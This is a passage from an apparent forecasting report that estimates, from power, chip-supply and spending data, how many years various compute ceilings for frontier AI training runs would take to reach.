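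Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself, but the rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip. The cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW), about as much as 23,000 American households use. A run of 2 x 10^29 FLOP, the size that the fourfold trend implies for 2030, would be 5,000 times as large. With the same equipment and run length, it would need about 135 gigawatts (GW), or a ninth of US generating capacity.

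Epoch AI expected three changes to shrink that figure. Chips had been getting 1.28 times more efficient each year, which makes them about four times as efficient by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the FLOP from each watt. Runs had also been lengthening by 20 per cent a year, and a run that lasts three times as long needs a third of the power at any moment. The result is

**27 MW x 5,000 / (4 x 2 x 3) = 5.6 GW**

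which Epoch AI rounds to 6 GW. Power needs rise in proportion to the size of the run, so at 2030 efficiency the three ceilings based on Grok 4 would take about 0.15, 1.5 and 15 GW (arithmetic).

The assumption about run length is the least certain of the three. Llama 3.1 trained for 72 days, so a threefold increase would mean a run of about seven months, but press reports put GPT-6 Astra's run at 90 to 120 days. If the largest runs in 2030 last only 100 days, the middle ceiling would require 3 GW and the highest 30 GW.

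But chips are improving faster than Epoch AI assumed. According to Epoch AI's data, Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW of IT power, which is the capacity that feeds the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50 per cent. Meta plans about 1.6 GW of IT power at its Hyperion site, which would have 4.1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. That is 2.8 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2 on about a third more IT power. The table converts both sites' efficiency into the total power needed for a nine-month run at 25 per cent of 8-bit peak speed. It uses Epoch AI's default figures for overheads, adding 40 per cent at Colossus 2 and 20 per cent at Hyperion.

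| Ceiling | With Colossus 2's chips (2026) | With Hyperion's planned chips (2028) | Epoch AI's 2024 method (2030) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 x 10^27 FLOP | 0.5 GW | 0.2 GW | 0.15 GW |
| 5 x 10^28 FLOP | 5 GW | 2 GW | 1.5 GW |
| 5 x 10^29 FLOP | 51 GW | 21 GW | 15 GW |

Power would not stop a developer from reaching the lowest ceiling, since the five largest sites each already have more than half a gigawatt. Reaching the middle ceiling would take a campus slightly larger than any now running, with chips due within about a year. Reaching the highest would take more power than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

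A later forecast implies a smaller run in 2030. A report by EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, and Epoch AI forecasts that training a leading model will need more than 4 GW by then, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. By the 2024 method, 4 GW would allow a run of about 1.3 x 10^29 FLOP (calculated here), which is well above the middle ceiling but only a quarter of the highest.

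### What one campus can supply

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, enough for runs of 10^28 to 3 x 10^29 FLOP. The middle ceiling falls inside that range and the highest lies above it. Reaching 2 x 10^29 with 5 GW would take more than 300 days, but a run stops being worth extending after 8.6 months.

The local power supply sets the upper limit. The largest American power station, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW, less than half of what the highest ceiling would require. Long-term contracts already cover much of the output of existing plants, and the most recent stations above 3 GW took around five years to build. Northern Virginia, the country's biggest cluster of data centres, had about 5 GW of power for nearly 300 data centres. Epoch AI expected that to reach about 10 GW by 2030 and concluded that one local network was unlikely to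 supply a training run with more than 10 GW.

Since then, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis. The table lists some of the records, along with the ones Epoch AI expected in September.

| Date | Site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
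| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| February 2027 (planned) | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 1,676 MW |
| March 2028 (planned) | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,925 MW |
| May 2028 (planned) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

The New Carlisle data center passed a gigawatt of power capacity in October, and Colossus 2 had overtaken it by late November. These capacity estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). An error of a factor of 1.4 would shift the headroom by about four months.

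The planned records grow much more slowly than past ones. From June 2026 to May 2028 they rise 2.4-fold, or about 1.6-fold a year, whereas the ten-month doubling would have produced a site of about 4.6 GW by then (arithmetic). Epoch AI's list may miss some growth because it includes only sites where construction has started, and a company that broke ground in early 2027 could conceivably open a large site before May 2028. But that site would have to be twice the size of Microsoft's to restore the trend.

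Extrapolating either trend to 2030 gives figures that are hard to believe. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading clusters had doubled every 13 months since 2019, and projected that the largest would need 9 GW in June 2030, which they note is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial facility uses. A nine-month run on that cluster would reach about 2.3 x 10^29 FLOP, less than half the highest ceiling. The faster trend since 2024 would give 26 GW by the same date. Pilz and colleagues consider power, rather than chips or money, the main threat to continued growth.

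### Years to each ceiling

If the largest run grows in proportion to both the power of the largest site and the efficiency of its chips, its annual growth factor is the product of theirs. If power grows 2.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.28-fold, the largest run grows 2.9-fold a year. The table applies the headroom formula to this pair of rates and to the alternatives.

| Growth in site power | Growth in efficiency | 10 times the frontier | 100 times | 1,000 times |
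|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x (records since 2024) | 1.43x (implied by the same sites) | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 2.3x (records since 2024) | 1.28x (chips, 2010 to 2024) | 2.1 years | 4.3 years | 6.4 years |
| 2.0x (leading clusters since 2019) | 1.34x (the same clusters) | 2.3 years | 4.7 years | 7.0 years |
| 1.6x (planned records to 2028) | 1.28x (chips, 2010 to 2024) | 3.2 years | 6.4 years | 9.6 years |

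Epoch AI found that computing capacity at the largest site doubles every seven months while its power doubles every ten, which implies a 1.43-fold gain in computation per watt each year. That rate is probably the better guide for the next year or two, because Hyperion's planned chips imply an even larger gain. For projections over a decade, the 1.28-fold rate has a longer record behind it.

All four rows assume that the largest run keeps using the same share of the largest site for the same length of time. That share is small today. At 140 kW per 72-chip rack, the 100,000 chips used for GPT-6 Astra would draw about 190 MW, less than a sixth of the IT power at Colossus 2. A developer could do a run six times as large without any new power, and longer runs would increase training compute further.

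Using all of that slack would cut the headroom sharply. Suppose site capacity grows only about twofold a year, as in the last row, from the 1.475 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. Some site would then have the 43 million needed for the highest ceiling in summer 2031, and a nine-month run there would reach 5 x 10^29 FLOP in spring 2032. That is about 5.5 years away, compared with 9.6 years in the table if Grok 4 is still the frontier.

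### How quickly developers can get more power

New data centres go up faster than the grid expands. Large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power, according to Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub. These times may be slightly too short, because Epoch AI uses the earliest date a site could have passed each milestone. Colossus 2 had no working chips in early September 2025 and had reached 946 MW nine months later.

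Connecting that much demand to the public grid can take far longer. In 2024 Epoch AI reported that new transmission lines typically take about ten years, that the average wait to connect a new power plant to the grid was five years, and that transformers could take two years to arrive. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, so developers who want speed have a reason to generate their own electricity next to their chips.

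Amazon and Meta are already building large gas plants beside their biggest data centres, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale*, drawing on Epoch AI's research, reports that xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

Cost is unlikely to stop developers. Epoch AI put a gas plant at about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 if it captures its carbon emissions. At those prices, 15 GW would cost $14 billion to $38 billion to build, while Pilz and colleagues expect the largest cluster of 2030 to have $200 billion of hardware. Epoch AI estimated that paying for all their own power plants and fuel would add about 20 per cent to what developers spent on chips in 2024, and 40 per cent by 2030. The United States has also built at this scale before, adding a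 net 25 GW of gas capacity a year from 2000 to 2010. Pipelines could still delay new plants. Epoch AI thought that power on this scale would take three to five years from the decision to build, so for the highest ceiling developers would have to decide between 2027 and 2029.

Governments can slow construction more abruptly. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid. Companies had asked for 474 GW of new connections, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, although demand on that grid had never exceeded 91 GW, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. ERCOT, the grid's operator, stopped letting large data centres switch on until it had checked the first group of projects.

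Many of those requests will not lead to a data centre. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates that companies will build half of all proposed data centres above 100 MW, and that half of those built will reach their planned power. Even a quarter of the data-centre requests in Texas would be 107 GW, more than the grid's record demand (own calculation).

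ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) counts only 17 large data centres and cryptocurrency sites that the pause affects through the end of 2026, with a combined peak demand of 6.6 GW over five years. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that the first group of about 300 projects would not move forward until mid-December. A delay of four and a half months would add at most that much headroom, and only if the developer closest to the ceiling needed one of the affected sites. None of the sites that Epoch AI expects to set a power record by May 2028 is in Texas.

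The audit could have a longer effect by delaying the planning that follows it. ERCOT expected to publish a transmission plan for the first group in autumn 2027, but in August it did not yet know how far the audit would push back its studies, according to Utility Dive. Developers have ways around the queue. ERCOT offers large customers a route to connection if they let it cut their supply when local lines are overloaded, and sites with no grid connection generally fall outside its process. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that New York began a year-long halt on similar projects in July. If more states followed, headroom would grow, but companies would have more reason to build their own gas plants or use sites elsewhere.

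### Splitting a run between sites

A developer that cannot get 15 GW at one site might get it across several. Each site would process part of every batch of data, and the sites would combine their adjustments to the model before starting the next batch. They would need to communicate only once per batch, whereas chips within a site communicate at every layer.

Spreading a training run across distant data centres adds little delay. Epoch AI imagined an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connecting data centres across the United States. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each update needs two trips, so a 300-day run could fit in 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, that would allow a run of about 6 x 10^31 FLOP, more than 100 times the highest ceiling.

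The amount of data is a bigger problem, because the sites have to exchange one number for every parameter in the model. Epoch AI took a model with 16 trillion parameters, stored each number in 8 bits, and sent the data through a single modern network switch that carries 51.2 terabits a second:

**2 x 16 trillion x 8 bits / 51.2 terabits per second = 5 seconds**

At five seconds per update, the largest run possible in 300 days is about 3 x 10^28 FLOP, between the lowest and middle ceilings. On these assumptions, the largest run grows in proportion to bandwidth, so a run at the middle ceiling would need about 86 terabits a second, or two such switches, and one at the highest about 860, or 17 switches. Epoch AI thinks that 8 to 32 switches for each pair of sites is achievable, since Google has built links of that kind, and that each switch will be several times faster by 2030.

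Epoch AI expects 4,000 to 20,000 terabits a second of bandwidth between sites by the end of the decade, enough for runs of 3 x 10^29 to 2 x 10^31 FLOP. The bottom of that range is below the highest ceiling, so in a bad case bandwidth could still limit runs before that ceiling does. But laying more fibre is cheap compared with the chips, and Epoch AI considers it much easier than finding the power.

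Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, which is the clearest precedent Epoch AI cites. That run took about 5 x 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's total, and the distance between the sites is unknown. It shows that training across sites works, but not whether developers could do it across different power grids for a run a thousand times as large.

Epoch AI also estimated how much power one company could gather this way. It expected American data centre capacity to grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW used for ordinary computing and 30 GW for AI. If the leading company had a third of the AI capacity and devoted 80 per cent of that to one run, it would have about 8 GW. Allowing for uncertainty in each step, Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 x 10^28 to 2 x 10^30 FLOP.

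AI's power use has since grown faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, and the EPRI report projects that AI capacity in the United States alone will exceed 50 GW by 2030. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a total of 15.7 GW of IT power. A company that controlled a third of that and put 80 per cent of its share into one run would have about 4 GW today, 3.3 times as much as Colossus 2. Linking sites would therefore give a one-time increase that works out to about 1.1 years of growth at the 2.9-fold annual rate.

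The same shares of 50 GW would give one run about 13 GW in 2030. By Epoch AI's 2024 method, that supports 4.3 x 10^29 FLOP, just short of the highest ceiling. Fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach that ceiling in July 2030. If developers can link their sites on this scale and are willing to give most of their chips to one run, power would delay reaching the ceiling by perhaps a year. If they have to keep each run on one campus, the delay would be closer to two years when the run uses the whole site, and longer when it doesn't.

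## If chip production sets the pace

Even with enough electricity, developers need chips, and chip makers cannot meet demand. If the largest training run could grow only as fast as chip sales have grown since 2024, it would reach ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 times the frontier in 2.5, 5.0 and 7.5 years (arithmetic). But the largest run uses only about 1 per cent of the world's AI chips, so it could grow faster than supply for several years.

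### Which part is in short supply

An AI chip has two main parts: logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data. TSMC makes almost all the logic dies from silicon wafers, mostly in Taiwan, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC then joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

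AI chip production has more slack in advanced logic than in packaging or memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. Phones and PCs use much of the remaining logic. AI chip designers can therefore get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but getting more packaging or memory mostly requires new factories.

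Packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from between 13,000 and 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. As packaging eased, memory became the bottleneck, partly because newer chips need more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. Memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in the four designers' spending on components between 2024 and 2025.

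Memory makers confirm the shortage. In December 2025 a Micron executive called it "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry. Micron has suggested that it can supply only half to two-thirds of the demand it expects from key customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. Switching factories from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory adds only limited supply, because a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory can take about three times as many wafers. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

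In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the memory shortage would probably last through 2027. It expected the supply of advanced logic to tighten next, as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to the same manufacturing process as the latest phone chips. TechSoda's advisory newsletter, *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, also describes memory as the binding limit, with packaging easing in mid-2026. Nvidia approved three suppliers of the next generation of memory in June, but early estimates still put SK Hynix's share of the Rubin orders at 60 to 70 per cent.

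A shortage like this adds only months of headroom unless it also slows the growth of chip output, in which case the delay can grow to years. If chip makers could get only half to two-thirds of the memory they wanted, but output still grew 2.5-fold a year, the delay would be five to nine months (calculated from these figures).

### How fast supply is growing

In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* had earlier estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the earlier estimate.

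The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods. Epoch AI fitted the earlier trend to quarterly sales too, according to Feedbagel's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. That trend included 2023, when sales grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT. The newer trend starts after that surge and is the better guide to the next few years, since such a rush is unlikely to happen again.

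The total stock of chips has been growing slightly faster than new sales, because the stock was small before the surge. The stock tripled in 2025, while the computing power added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. If sales keep growing at a constant rate, growth in the stock will slow towards that rate. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold.

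Two rough checks give similar growth rates. The largest cloud companies' capital spending is growing 70 per cent a year and each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power, which together imply 2.2-fold yearly growth in computing power. Google's own chips, called TPUs, amounted to 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to 2.6-fold growth a year.

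Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not booked any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

More powerful chips account for about half of the growth in computing power. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so 2.5-fold annual growth in total computing power implies that the number of chips also grows about 1.6-fold a year. If memory makers could supply only enough for the same number of chips each year, all the growth would come from better chips. The table shows how long the ceilings would last if the largest training run grew as fast as supply.

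| Growth in supply | 10 times the frontier | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x (all designers' sales since 2022) | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 2.5x (all designers' sales since 2024) | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 2.3x (Nvidia's stock of computing power since 2019) | 2.8 years | 5.5 years | 8.3 years |
| 1.6x (better chips, but no more of them) | 4.9 years | 9.8 years | 14.7 years |

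The Nvidia rate comes from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA chip production*, an older dataset. The last row is an extreme case, since memory makers are adding capacity. The slower growth in the middle rows is more plausible, but it would limit the largest training run only if its share of the world's chips stayed constant.

### How many chips each ceiling takes

On the same assumptions as for single sites, a nine-month run would need 43 million H100-equivalents at the highest ceiling and a tenth as many with each step down. The world had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025. Only between 12 and 16 million of those were in use, because chips take three to six months to go from sale to use.

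No one has published a total for the stock of AI chips at the end of 2026, but the sales trend gives a rough estimate. Chip makers sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since then, chip makers will sell another 33 million during 2026. That would bring cumulative sales to 53 million, of which about 42 million would still be working at the end of the year (own calculation). The table compares this stock with what the ceilings require.

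| Ceiling | H100-equivalents for a nine-month run | Share of working chips, end of 2026 | H100-equivalents for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 x 10^27 FLOP | 0.43 million | 1% | 1.2 million |
| 5 x 10^28 FLOP | 4.3 million | 10% | 12 million |
| 5 x 10^29 FLOP | 43 million | about 100% | 117 million |

The total is more reliable than the figures for some individual companies. Nvidia, which reports its revenue from computing hardware, sold about two-thirds of the computing power in the last quarter of 2025. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* are least certain for Amazon's chips, which made up only about 5 per cent of that quarter's total.

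Chinese developers face a much tighter limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent has gone to the United States. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. This implies a total of about 2 million, less than half of what a nine-month run at the middle ceiling would take.

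China cannot easily close the gap with its own chips. Huawei sold about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, 3 per cent of the world total, and the United States and its allies restrict exports of the memory Huawei needs. If China's stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 4.3 million H100-equivalents in late 2026, but a single developer would then need every AI chip in the country to reach the middle ceiling. That ceiling, like the lowest, would therefore probably constrain American developers well before Chinese ones.

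### How long runs can outgrow supply

The largest training run has used a shrinking share of the world's chips. Grok 3 trained on about 100,000 H100s when roughly 5 million H100-equivalents were working worldwide, or 2 per cent of the total. The 100,000 Blackwell chips behind GPT-6 Astra equal about 270,000 H100s, which works out to around 1 per cent of the chips working in mid-2026. Total chip supply therefore cannot by itself explain why the record for training compute has hardly moved since early 2025, although scarce chips do make a large run more expensive. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

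The next table gives the earliest date a developer could finish a run at each ceiling using a given share of the world's working chips. The dates hold if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and the developer can link the chips, wherever they are.

| Share of the world's working chips | 5 x 10^27 FLOP | 5 x 10^28 FLOP | 5 x 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for 100 days (about what Astra used) | May 2028 | November 2030 | May 2033 |
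| 1% for nine months | October 2027 | March 2030 | September 2032 |
| 5% for nine months | already possible | July 2028 | December 2030 |
| 20% for nine months | already possible | January 2027 | June 2029 |

If a training run used 20 per cent of the world's chips instead of 1 per cent, the highest ceiling would be reached more than three years sooner. Staying on the old fourfold trend from Grok 4 would take a much smaller share. On that trend, a nine-month run would need about 3.5 per cent of the chips to reach the middle ceiling and about 7.5 per cent to reach the highest (arithmetic).

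Several developers already have shares of that size. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 11 to 14 per cent of the working total. Anthropic probably had over a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The three together used 20 to 30 per cent. Google owned about 5 million, but it used roughly half of its AI chips for its cloud business and some of the rest for non-frontier work such as recommender systems. The five leading developers, including Google's and Meta's AI laboratories, probably used less than half of the world's computing power.

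A developer can therefore grow faster than supply by taking chips from other users. OpenAI's stock rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most developers have to rent because five cloud companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

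OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, and chips get 40 per cent more efficient each year, OpenAI would have about 21 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, or a fifth of the world's working chips if the 2.5-fold trend continues (arithmetic). Broadcom's plan to help finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028 covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. At the efficiency Meta plans for Hyperion, 20 gigawatts would power about 50 million H100-equivalents, more than a nine-month run at the highest ceiling would need.

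How long this can last depends on how much faster the developers' computing power grows than the world's. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power quadrupled each year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their combined share would rise 1.6-fold a year. It would reach 80 per cent between the end of 2028 and mid-2029, about two years sooner than if the world's computing power tripled each year. OpenAI alone would reach 40 per cent, the largest share assumed for any one laboratory in Epoch AI's 2024 study, between spring and autumn 2028 (arithmetic).

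These dates are probably too early because developers would have to outbid cloud customers, recommender systems and each other for the remaining chips. OpenAI's 2027 target already implies slower growth of about 3.5-fold a year. But even at fourfold growth, developers have about two years before their share of the world's chips stops rising quickly.

Suppose the largest run grows fourfold a year until the end of 2028 and 2.5-fold a year after that. The lowest ceiling would last 1.7 years, the same as if fourfold growth continued. The middle one would last 4.0 years instead of 3.3, and the highest 6.5 years instead of 5.0. Each additional year of fourfold growth before the slowdown would shorten the headroom under the middle and highest ceilings by about half a year. Fourfold growth could also last longer if a developer put more of its own chips into its largest run.

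### The 2024 estimate for 2030

Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that chip production would allow training runs of 10^29 to 5 x 10^30 FLOP by 2030, with a median of 9 x 10^29. The bottom of that range is twice the middle ceiling, and the median is above the highest ceiling, 5 x 10^29. The study therefore implied that developers would more likely than not have enough chips to reach all three ceilings by 2030.

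Epoch AI estimated that the world would make 10 million to 37 million advanced wafers by 2030. It assumed that about a fifth of them would go to data-centre AI chips, and that output of these chips would grow 30 to 100 per cent a year as packaging and memory expanded. It also assumed that one laboratory would own 10 to 40 per cent of the resulting chips and use about 80 per cent of its share for training, in a run lasting two to nine months. The median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for training, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

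Production has since outpaced several of the figures behind that estimate:

| Measure | Figure in the 2024 study | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H100 sales in 2024 | 1.5 to 2 million | 2.7 million, including the H200 |
| Packaging wafers a month, end of 2024 | 33,000 to 35,000 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| Packaging wafers a month, end of 2025 | 53,000 to 56,000 (at TSMC's planned 60% growth) | 65,000 to 75,000 |
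| Yearly growth in memory | 45% (volume, one analyst firm's forecast) | 94% in 2025 (value) |

The memory figures are not directly comparable because a shortage raises prices, so the value of sales grows faster than the volume. Packaging capacity is the clearest evidence. It grew about 2.2-fold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, faster than the highest growth rate Epoch AI assumed for chip output.

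The bottom of the 2024 range now looks too low. It assumed one laboratory would have 20 million H100-equivalents for training in 2030, but OpenAI's plans imply about that many in total by the end of 2027. A laboratory that had a quarter of the world's chips and used 80 per cent of them for training would reach the median of 100 million when the world stock reached 500 million. Cumulative sales would pass that in mid-2029 if they kept growing 2.5-fold a year, and around the end of 2029 if growth slowed to 1.5-fold after 2027 (arithmetic).

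A shortage of money could slow chip sales before then. Speed per dollar rises 1.3-fold a year, so buyers would have to spend 1.9 times as much on chips each year to sustain 2.5-fold growth. By our calculation, the chips sold in 2027 would cost about $1 trillion and those sold in 2028 about $2 trillion. The big cloud companies' forecast capital spending is at most $1.2 trillion a year, which would not cover the 2028 chips.

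Even if quarterly chip sales stopped growing at the end of 2027, a developer could reach the highest ceiling, 5 x 10^29 FLOP, in autumn 2029, earlier than the fourfold trend from Grok 4 would reach it. The world would have about 213 million working H100-equivalents around the end of 2028. A developer with a quarter of them would have to use four-fifths of its chips, or 43 million, on one run for nine months.

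## If developers spend their compute on other things

Money, power and chips limit how large a training run can be, but developers have stayed well below those limits. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about four times as many chips as it would need to complete a run with ten times Grok 4's training compute in nine months, yet Grok 4 is still the largest known run. How many years of headroom a ceiling provides therefore also depends on how developers use their chips.

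### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to take about 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

Epoch AI has two estimates for GPT-4.5, 6.4 x 10^25 and 2.1 x 10^26 FLOP, and the higher one fits the cost better. Epoch AI makes the rough assumption that pretraining GPT-4.5 cost $200 million, which would pay for about 2 x 10^26 FLOP at Grok 4's cost per FLOP (arithmetic).

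OpenAI could use less compute because reinforcement learning had become a more efficient way to improve a model. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in all later stages. Around September 2024, researchers found methods that made tripling the compute for the later stages at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining, while adding far less to the total. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a developer spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on reinforcement learning, instead of $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies between tests.

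GPT-4.5 had also sold badly for its size. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 15 times the price of its smaller GPT-4o, according to the online technical notes *GPT 4.5*. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs well-designed practice tasks that take time to build. Rivals were gaining customers, so OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning on a smaller model, which was faster.

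Epoch AI expected this saving to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and then tripling reinforcement learning would double the compute of the whole run (arithmetic). Epoch AI therefore expected this growth to last little more than a year and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It warned that a shortage of good data or practice tasks could prove it wrong.

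### What is known about GPT-6

The prediction was right. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run, carried out at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even the lowest rough figure given earlier for Astra, 3 x 10^26 FLOP, is above the higher estimate for GPT-4.5.

*GPT 6*, a commentator's table of approximate dates, puts the start of Astra's training around January 2026 and the end of its pretraining around July, a longer run than the 90 to 120 days reported in the press. If 100,000 chips, each equal to 2.53 H100s, ran for 180 days at 30 per cent utilisation, the total works out to about 2.3 x 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or half that in 16-bit. The table does not show that the whole cluster worked on Astra throughout, so 1.4 x 10^27 is still a reasonable middle figure.

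On that figure, OpenAI's largest run grew 3.4-fold a year between GPT-4 and Astra. The range of estimates for Astra gives growth of 2.2-fold to 4.1-fold a year. Growth paused with GPT-5 and then resumed, but the average rate over the period is below the old trend.

Serving the resulting model has also become cheaper. OpenAI's announcement of Astra lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $75 and $150 for GPT-4.5. Prices include a profit margin, so they are only a loose guide to cost, but a record training run evidently no longer produces a model that few customers can afford. Extra reinforcement learning, unlike a larger pretraining run, does not usually require a bigger model.

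### How developers divide their compute

Developers use their chips for research, training and running models for customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half for serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research and training took a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 also went to research and training.

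Developers spend only a small part of their research budgets on the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that part at about 10 per cent for OpenAI in 2024 ($500 million of $5 billion). They found 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

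A developer could therefore do a much larger run by moving money within its existing budget. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of 5 x 10^27 FLOP, the lowest ceiling, would cost about $4.9 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research and training, the run would take about a fifth of that half, twice the share that final runs took in 2024.

The next table makes the same comparison in chips. It shows the share of each developer's chips at the end of 2025 that a nine-month training run at the lowest ceiling would have needed, assuming the chips ran at 25 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed.

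| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share needed for 5 x 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 27% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 36% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 43% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 69% |

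These shares have since fallen. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled again in 2026, the run would now need about 6 per cent of the company's chips.

### Whether serving users crowds out training

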